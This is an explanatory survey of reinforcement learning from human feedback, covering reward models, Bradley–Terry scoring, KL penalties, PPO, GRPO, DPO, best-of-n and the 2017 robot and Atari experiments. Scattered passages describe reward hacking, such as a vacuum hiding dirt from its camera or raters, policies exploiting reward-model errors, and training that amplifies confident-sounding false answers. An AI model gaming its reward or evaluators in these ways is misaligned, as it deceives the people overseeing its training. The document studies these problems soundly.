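# Learning from human feedback in robotics, translation, summarisation, question answering and instruction following

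## Why machines are trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. People indicate which samples of the machine's behaviour are better, and a second model learns from their answers to predict how people would score new samples. Developers then train the machine to earn higher scores from this model. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for success but most people can recognise it. It is best known from chat assistants such as ChatGPT, though researchers had tried it on simulated robots and games years earlier.

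Take a backflip. Anyone can tell whether a simulated one-legged robot has done one, but it is much harder to define a backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds. Three researchers spent two hours on such a definition and published it in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). At each instant the robot earned

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

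The robot learned to flip using the formula, but its creators found the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip trained on about 900 human judgements. The formula has no term for a clean landing or smooth movement, which a viewer notices immediately. A good summary of a news article is even harder to define, because it has no obvious quantity to measure, such as height or spin.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

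Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called a reward for how well it did, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In an Atari game, the reward could be the points scored. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. A game-playing policy picks a joystick movement given the current screen, and a language model's policy picks the next word given the text so far.

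*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four reasons why it is difficult to decide what should earn a reward. The best known is reward hacking, in which a system collects the reward without doing the job. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns its reward when its camera detects no dirt, it may cover the dirt up. Another difficulty is that a reward usually has to guide the learner as well as define the goal. A robot that earns a point only for a complete flip may never do one by chance. Partial credit for rotating would give it some guidance, but it might then learn only to rotate.

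The other two difficulties concern the size of the numbers. Some events should never happen, but the standard algorithms don't work with an infinite penalty, so the designer has to choose a finite one. Zhao and colleagues, who simulated cancer treatment in 2009, set the patient's death at −60, and it is hard to say why −60 is better than −50 or −500. Where there are several goals, such as a smaller tumour and a less toxic dose, the designer must also decide how much weight to give each, often without knowing which weights would produce acceptable behaviour.

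One way around this is to show the machine what to do. In imitation learning, a policy copies demonstrations, as when a robot arm repeats a movement that a person has guided it through. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to a model that already has general training. For example, a language model might train further on several thousand summaries that people wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain them.

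Demonstrations also have limits. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike theirs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that machines that imitate people struggle to outperform them, and that people often don't demonstrate what they want a machine to do. For example, a driver who tailgates may well prefer a self-driving car that keeps its distance. Many rewards can also explain the same demonstration, so inverse reinforcement learning may recover the wrong one.

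A human judge has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce or define it, so the machine can in principle become better than its judges at the task. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score in full. A second model, known as a reward model, therefore learns from a small number of human judgements and scores the rest of the practice. Training a machine to do a backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice and less than an hour of a person's time.

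Kaufmann and colleagues say it is contested whether human judgement solves reward hacking, because a system may learn to exploit errors in people's judgements. For example, a vacuum cleaner that can hide dirt from a camera might also be able to hide it from a person.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers in translation and summarisation had automatic scores long before they had reward models. The two most common scores measure an output's word overlap with a reference text written by a person.

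BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced for translation in 2002, starts from the machine's output. It is based on the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and on the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. Call these shares p₁ to p₄. The score is their geometric mean, multiplied by a penalty B that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference:

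BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in 2004, in its basic form measures the share of the reference summary's words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) that the machine's summary contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

Neither score depends on meaning. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday", and ignore capital letters:

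| Output | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The committee approved the proposal on Tuesday | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| On Tuesday members voted the plan down | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0.43 |

The first output is false but scores far higher than the second, which is correct but gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. This case is extreme, and researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such errors partly average out and the score can still separate a poor system from a much better one. Using BLEU as a reward is riskier, because training then pushes the policy towards overlap even where overlap doesn't reflect quality. Both scores also require a reference for every text, so they cannot be used to grade an answer to a question that no person has yet answered.

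### What feedback costs the person giving it

Raters, the people who do the judging, are most often asked which of two outputs is better. Such comparisons are quick to make. When Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, the average answer took three to five seconds. But each answer provides only about one bit of information, so a reward model can easily learn to reward an irrelevant feature that happened to be present in the preferred clips.

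Ranking more outputs at once yields more comparisons. A ranking of four outputs contains six, but the rater has to keep all four in mind. With text, ranking several outputs can also save time, because a rater who has already read a long article needs little extra time to judge several summaries of it. Kaufmann and colleagues credit this observation to Ziegler and colleagues.

A rating judges a single output on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars, without needing a second output for comparison. Raters have nothing in front of them to keep their standard steady, so an output rated three in the morning may be rated four by the afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easier to give than a star rating, but the rater's standard can drift in the same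 way.

Corrections demand the most from the rater, because rewriting a sentence or pushing a robot's arm onto a better path takes time and at least some skill at the task. But a correction shows what would have been better, as well as that something was wrong. People are sometimes willing to do the extra work. In a 2015 study by Jain and colleagues, users could teach a robot by re-ranking its proposed movements or by adjusting one of them. They tended to re-rank when the robot had many possible movements and to correct when the task was complex.

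Clicks take no extra effort from users, who produce them in the course of what they were already doing. But clicks are hard to interpret, because a shopper who clicks on a machine-translated product listing may have liked the translation or the price. They are also usually bandit feedback, meaning feedback on only the one output the user saw.

The effort a judgement takes also depends on how much behaviour the rater sees. Wirth and colleagues distinguish judgements of single actions, of situations, and of whole trajectories, which are full records of what a system encountered and did. In chess, judging which of two moves is better takes a strong player who can foresee the consequences, while it is far easier to tell which of two finished games went better for White. But judging whole games makes learning harder, because the algorithm has to work out which of some forty moves were responsible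 for the result.

These forms can be combined. Researchers often start with demonstrations, which contain a lot of information, and then refine the result with comparisons, which are easy to collect and can focus on whatever the system still gets wrong.

### From small control problems to chatbots

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed reinforcement learning from preferences in place of numerical rewards. The name came about ten years later, in papers on language models, which may be why many people believe RLHF began with chatbots. Methods that train on a person's direct approval or disapproval, such as TAMER from 2009, predate the 2011 work.

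*Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, was one of the 2011 proposals. Its algorithm tried each available action in a given situation, followed the current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. A model then learned to predict such rankings in new situations. The rankings were computed from a known reward, without human involvement.

The other came from Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, whose motivating problem was robot swarms. An expert can see whether a swarm is behaving well, but can neither demonstrate the behaviour nor say what reward each robot should get. Their method was a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and uses it to choose the next policy. The following year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer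 and Sebag, 2012) kept the loop but changed how the robot chooses policies, so that the expert would have fewer demonstrations to judge.

The estimate of the expert's taste is a weighted sum. The algorithm describes each demonstration by a list **u** of the fractions of time that the robot spent in each of several kinds of situation, and gives it the value

J(**u**) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D

with weights chosen so that, as far as possible, preferred demonstrations come out ahead by a clear margin. Many sets of weights fit a handful of answers. The algorithm therefore looks for a new policy that would be valuable under the weights on which it beats the current best, while counting the current best under the weights on which it does not. That favours policies that are both promising and informative to ask about. Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work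 as hand-coded, which does not fit *APRIL*, where a clustering procedure built them from the robot's own sensor and motor readings.

Akrour and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, it needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, even though the latter started from an expert's demonstration. A formula stood in for the expert who ranked the results. On the cancer problem, it favoured whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The experiments show that a few reliable rankings can be enough for a small problem, but they did not test how the method would cope with a tired or inconsistent person.

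Much of the early work has the same gap. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole demonstrations with short clips because they thought people would find these more manageable. Their model assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to it. They tested the model with an automated expert that chose clips in just that way, so the test favoured the model.

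Some researchers went beyond toy problems. Kupcsik and colleagues had a real robot arm pass a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running, and trained it on the recipients' preferences, supplemented by ratings out of ten. The handovers improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 updates, although Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many judgements this took. Wirth and Fürnkranz trained a chess program on preferences drawn from the symbols that commentators use to mark good and bad moves. The program approached the strength of a well-tuned hand-written evaluation, but its best results required 2.12 million preferences, even though it described each position with only 15 numbers. Typical toy problems of the period required between 5 and 40 preferences.

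In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, dropped the features. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and trained simulated robots and Atari players on the judgements of people who knew nothing about the algorithm. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the clips were so short that this took less than ten times as much human time. That made the method practical for problems large enough to interest the rest of the field.

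Between 2017 and 2020 researchers extended human feedback to language, first in translation and then in summarisation, where the rater reads a text instead of watching a clip. Question answering followed in 2021, and early in 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a model trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT appeared that November, eleven years after the first papers on learning from preferences. Developers have since also used the method for image and music generators.

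## The shared procedure: from human judgements to a trained system

Most RLHF projects collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them and train the policy. Developers start with a policy that has some ability at the task. After training it, they check whether the new outputs are better by showing them to people, then usually collect more judgements and repeat the process.

### Samples and judgements

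The policy needs some ability at the start because raters can only choose among the things it produces. A language model straight from general training tends to continue a text instead of responding to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that such a model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Comparing two such continuations would teach a reward model very little about good answers, so developers begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Raters can then judge which of two real answers is better. In a simple game, the policy can begin by acting at random because it will occasionally do something worth rewarding.

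Developers then choose which outputs to show. The current policy is the obvious source, because the reward model will score similar outputs during training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They also included summaries from the initial policy, other systems and the people who wrote the posts, which gave the reward model a wider range of quality to learn from.

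Some pairs are more useful than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that if the reward model predicts that one output will win with probability p, the information in the rater's answer is proportional to p(1 − p). Other things being equal, an evenly matched pair gives about 25 times as much information as a pair with a 99% favourite. Developers can save money by asking about the pairs that the reward model is least sure of, although performance on some tasks got worse when Christiano and colleagues tried a rough version of this.

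Most projects ask people to compare outputs rather than rate them. Ratings drift over time and differ from person to person. Raters use a 0–100 scale in different ways, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. But ratings record how much better one output is than another, which comparisons do not. In translation, the evidence does not clearly favour comparisons.

Researchers can collect human judgements continuously or in batches. Christiano and colleagues collected them continuously, training the policy while raters compared clips of its behaviour and updating the reward model on their answers. If the policy learns a bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly, raters soon see it and can rank it lower.

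Stiennon and colleagues instead collected human judgements in large batches, and retrained on all their data after each one. They were worried about quality because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers did not. Working in batches gave them time to train raters, answer questions and check agreement. But the policy may change a lot between batches, so the reward model may have to score outputs unlike those it was trained on.

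### From comparisons to scores

A comparison only gives an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual way to get one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output i has a positive strength pᵢ, and that a rater prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An output of strength 3 would therefore beat an output of strength 1 three times out of four. It is easier to train a model whose scores can take any value, so let pᵢ = exp(rᵢ). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

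P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived by supposing that a rater perceives each output's score with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like, slightly lopsided curve, the rater's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes.

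Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual answers most probable. The probability of a whole set of independent answers is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to be as small as possible. For one comparison on prompt x, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

with natural logarithms, here and below. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the rater agrees, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

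Each judgement pushes the gap up or down, and the size of the push is the probability that the model gave to the opposite judgement. At a gap of 1, a rater who agrees with the model widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a rater who disagrees narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore depends on how many raters prefer an answer, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that only two-thirds of raters notice.

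Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the formula's prediction, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Developers therefore have to choose a zero, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The comparisons therefore give no direct evidence that a score of 3 on one question reflects a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

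For text, developers usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Lambert reports that they normally train it on each comparison only once, because reward models easily overfit.

Bradley–Terry allows for mistakes, but mainly between outputs of similar quality. At a score gap of 10, it gives a rater about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing the worse output, and people press the wrong key more often than that. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers favour each output, so the predicted probability becomes

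P(i beats j) = 0.9 × σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + 0.05

This can never fall below 0.05, so the loss can never exceed −log 0.05, which is about 3:

| Score gap | Loss if rater agrees | Loss if rater disagrees | Agrees, 10% random | Disagrees, 10% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.10 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 2.99 |

The gradient from a mistaken answer shrinks even more than the loss. At a gap of 10 it falls from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so a single mistake hardly changes the scores. But if the reward model wrongly gives a bad output a very high score, a rater who correctly rejects that output will also have almost no effect.

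### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to raise its score can drift towards outputs unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are little more than guesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which they call the reference policy, or π_ref. The policy π then earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

for output y on prompt x, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy produces an output twice as often as the reference did, that output loses 0.69β. An output that has become rarer gets a bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

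Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Suppose that R is higher for one output than for another. The policy can gain by producing the first a little more often, but doing so raises the penalty on it. The gains run out when R is equal for all outputs. Setting R to a constant and solving for π gives

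π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a policy might give one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The common answer's weight stays at 0.9, while the rare one's becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The average penalised reward is now 0.25. It would have been 0.10 if the policy had not changed, and −0.15 if the policy always gave the higher-scoring answer, because the penalty would have exceeded the reward.

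The result depends heavily on β. With β at 2, the better answer's probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, and with β at 0.1 it rises above 0.999. The starting policy also matters a great deal because the formula multiplies its probabilities, so an output with a probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward.

This is easy to calculate for two answers, but for a language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Developers therefore need a method that gets close to the optimum without computing Z(x).

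### Optimising the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard method in early work on language models. The policy produces a set of outputs, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each one did than expected, which is called its advantage. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Reusing the same outputs for several rounds of training saves effort but can change the policy far too much. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its probability before the update, and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a word had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that update earns no further credit. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random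 policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with the limit. Without it, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than random on one task. Replacing the limit with a KL penalty on each update gave an average of at most 0.74.

RLHF normally combines PPO's limit with the KL penalty from the previous section, because the limit restricts only each individual update, and many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restricts the total distance from the starting policy.

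PPO requires a lot of computation because it trains an extra network, called a value model, to predict how good an output will be. This network is often as large as the policy. The reward model usually scores a text only when it is complete, so the value model has to predict the quality of the whole text from an unfinished one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. The policy answers the same prompt many times, 64 times in DeepSeek's experiments, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. Each answer's advantage is

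A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 would get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting the average suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because it removes the arbitrary constant in the model's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable, because scores of 1.02, 1, 1 and 0.98 give the same advantages, so differences too small to mean anything can affect training as strongly as real ones. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on updates but puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

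DeepSeek first used GRPO on mathematics, where it raised a small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. After training, the model's most common answer was right more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts did not grow. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which training shifts probability towards good answers the model could already produce. DeepSeek later used GRPO for general training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

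Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a comparison is then

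loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

In the two-answer example, the logarithms at the optimum are 1.51 for the better answer and −0.49 for the worse one. Half the difference between them is 1, which equals the gap between the rewards. DPO can therefore adjust the policy until these ratios match the raters' choices. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes on pairs the policy still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarisation, short dialogue and controlling sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

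DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* contains some indirect evidence that this matters. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, taken either from the starting model or from the model as it improved. Answers from the improving model made little difference at first but clearly improved results later in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or Bradley–Terry fits the raters badly, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the raters' preferences by itself.

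Best-of-n requires no further training of the policy. It draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This makes every answer about n times as expensive, so some developers use it to produce examples and then fine-tune the policy on them, as Meta did for Llama 2. Selecting the best output still changes the probability of each answer, so one can measure how far best-of-n moves from the original policy. The usual formula is

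KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further step away from the original policy thus takes far more samples than the one before.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. It can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, by giving the better answer every time, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the same output rarely comes up twice, as long as n is not too large. Mroueh extended the bound to other measures of distance in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

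Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n samples beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 64. If all n + 1 samples have different scores, the new one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and people may not agree with those scores.

### Checking with people and repeating

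A rising score is weak evidence that the outputs are improving, because the policy is trained to raise the score and may do so by exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers therefore need people to judge the new policy's outputs, usually by comparing them with the old policy's outputs or with human work. These judgements also become training data for the next reward model, which can then score the kind of output the policy now produces.

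*DeepSeekMath* automates a similar loop for mathematics, using known answers in place of raters. After each round, DeepSeek retrained the reward model on new samples mixed with 10% of the old data, and made the current policy the new reference. Two rounds improved the results, and most of the gain came in the first.

Changing the reference also relaxes the KL penalty, because the penalty then measures distance only from the latest starting point. In the two-answer example, one round raised the better answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.45. A second round with the same rewards would raise it to 0.86, the same result as halving β at the start. Several rounds with a high β can therefore move a policy as far as one round with a low β, but the developer can check with people between rounds.

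Lambert describes how RLHF has become one part of a longer process, with leading chat models going through many rounds of training by 2026. Tülu 3, whose developers published the full recipe, was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million comparisons, and then about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. For some newer models, developers first train several specialists (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) and then combine their skills in a single model. Lambert writes that training on preferences mostly shapes style and other subtle qualities that are hard to measure.

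### Assumptions about raters

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score for each output can explain all the raters' choices. This works only if raters are consistent, want the same things, and can see what matters.

People's preferences are not always consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, and C is much shorter than A, and the rater judges each pair by that difference. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the three preferences are equally strong, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the rater's choices are quite predictable.

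Some researchers avoid the problem by working with the preferences directly. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For this rater, such a policy would give A, B and C equally often.

Differences between raters are harder to deal with. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Two raters would agree about that often on a pair of summaries if everyone preferred the first but had a 16% chance of choosing the second by mistake. They would also agree about that often if nobody made mistakes but 16% of people preferred the second. More answers help to show which summary is better if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but if it comes from taste, they only give a better estimate of how many people hold each view. A pool of anonymous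 answers, one from each person, can't distinguish the two cases, though asking the same person twice would help.

When developers pool judgements from raters who want different things, the reward model still produces a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the alternatives on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and that every pair comes up equally often. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model will therefore put B first, even though most raters prefer A to either alternative. A would have won if the developers had left out C, so the outcome can depend on which weak answers are in the data.

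One remedy is to give each rater a consistency parameter k, so that the chance of preferring i to j becomes σ(k(rᵢ − rⱼ)). At a score gap of 1, a careful rater with k = 2 would choose the better output 88% of the time, and a careless rater with k = 0.5 would choose it only 62% of the time. But Liu and colleagues point out that one person may be reliable on some topics and not on others. This method also treats all disagreement as error, so it cannot represent people who consistently have different preferences.

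Another approach is to estimate separate preferences for each person or group. Individual raters often give too few answers for this. *PEBS* describes the standard statistical solution, which is to blend each person's estimate with the average for everyone, relying more on the average when that person's data are poor. Finding hidden groups is more difficult. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of people in the second do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two outputs cannot identify such groups in general, and that raters need to rank at least three.

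Even perfect agreement among raters would not help with qualities they cannot see. Suppose two answers differ in one fact that raters cannot check, and 60% of them choose the false answer because it sounds more confident. The Bradley–Terry model gives the false answer a reward 0.41 higher, and adding raters would only make that estimate more precise. If the starting policy gave the two answers equally often, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 would give the false one 98% of the time. Optimisation can therefore turn a slight preference into near certainty. The same applies to harmless differences in taste, where the policy may almost stop producing what 40% of people prefer.

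*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether people always have a preference to measure. A person who has never thought about a subject will still pick an answer when asked, and might pick a different one tomorrow. The paper argues that answers reflect stable preferences to different degrees, depending on the task and the person, and that researchers lack tools to tell how well a given answer reflects one.

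How much these problems matter depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who provide evidence about something else, such as what a community finds offensive, and raters who have the authority to decide for themselves. Stiennon and colleagues used raters as stand-ins. They wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement but could not make all the comparisons themselves, so it made sense to train raters to agree with them. If raters are supposed to represent the public, selecting them for agreement with the designers excludes the people whose views the designers need to learn.

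## Simulated robots and Atari games

Simulated robot tasks and Atari games already have a reward, such as distance travelled or points scored, which makes it easy to check whether a machine has learned what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues hid this true reward from their policies, trained them on people's comparisons, and then used it to measure the results. They did this for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and also taught three new behaviours for which no reward existed.

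To hide the reward, the researchers blacked out the score in Atari games. They also let episodes continue after the robot fell over, because ending them early would have revealed that falling is bad.

### Three processes at once

The system trained the policy, collected raters' comparisons and trained the reward model at the same time, without pausing one process for another. For each pair of one- to two-second clips, raters could choose one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair.

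Raters judged whole clips, but the policy needed a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scored each step, and the Bradley–Terry formula used each clip's total score. A single comparison can't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip mattered. But if raters repeatedly prefer other clips to those in which the player's ship gets shot, the reward model can best fit the raters' choices by giving low scores to the steps those clips share.

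The system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward was the average of their scores. To choose which pairs to show raters, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions varied most. For example, suppose the models give the first clip of one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, and all give the first clip of another pair a 50% chance. The average is the same, but the second pair is less useful to ask about because all three models already rate its clips about equally good.

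Most raters were contractors, and they got detailed instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before rating an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Many of the instructions came close to stating the true reward. The experiments therefore tested whether people can convey a goal they have been given through their ratings, which is easier than getting people to agree on a goal.

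### Results with human raters

On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. To find out how much human error mattered, the researchers also used a scripted rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. They did better than scripted ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the researchers asked raters to prefer robots that were standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' preference guided training better.

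Policies trained with 1,400 scripted comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually leads to reward.

Results on Atari were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The best result was on Enduro, a racing game where the player overtakes other cars. A policy that starts by acting at random hardly ever overtakes, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Raters favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the true reward. A different algorithm, DQN, does about as well using the true reward, so the human feedback was partly making up for a weakness in the first algorithm.

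On Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human comparisons never learned to finish the first level. Scripted comparisons eventually worked nearly as well as the true reward on this game, so the human comparisons may have failed because people found the short clips confusing. Across the Atari games, training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted comparisons.

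The evidence from human raters is fairly limited because each result comes from a single run, while the results for scripted raters and the true reward are averages of three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so small differences between the results from human and scripted raters may be due to chance.

The authors also compared clips themselves for two of the robot tasks, because they lacked time, and for all three new behaviours: the backflip (900 comparisons), a two-legged robot moving forward on one leg (800), and driving level with other cars in Enduro (1,300). Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the backflip as something a non-expert can teach, but the experiments did not test this.

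Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further because the two costs were already similar. Leike and colleagues, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote in the same month that the number would have to fall before the method could handle real-world problems. If raters needed a minute for each comparison, the same 5,000 would take 83 hours and cost about $600.

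### Which parts mattered

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using scripted raters. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training produced the strangest behaviour. On Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that when feedback stops early, the policy later reaches situations that no rater has judged, and learns to seek out those that the reward model overrates.

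Using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. A longer clip gave the reward model more information than a short one, but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to work out what was happening even in a very short clip, and beyond that their time grew with the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which raters spent most of their time watching rather than working out what was happening.

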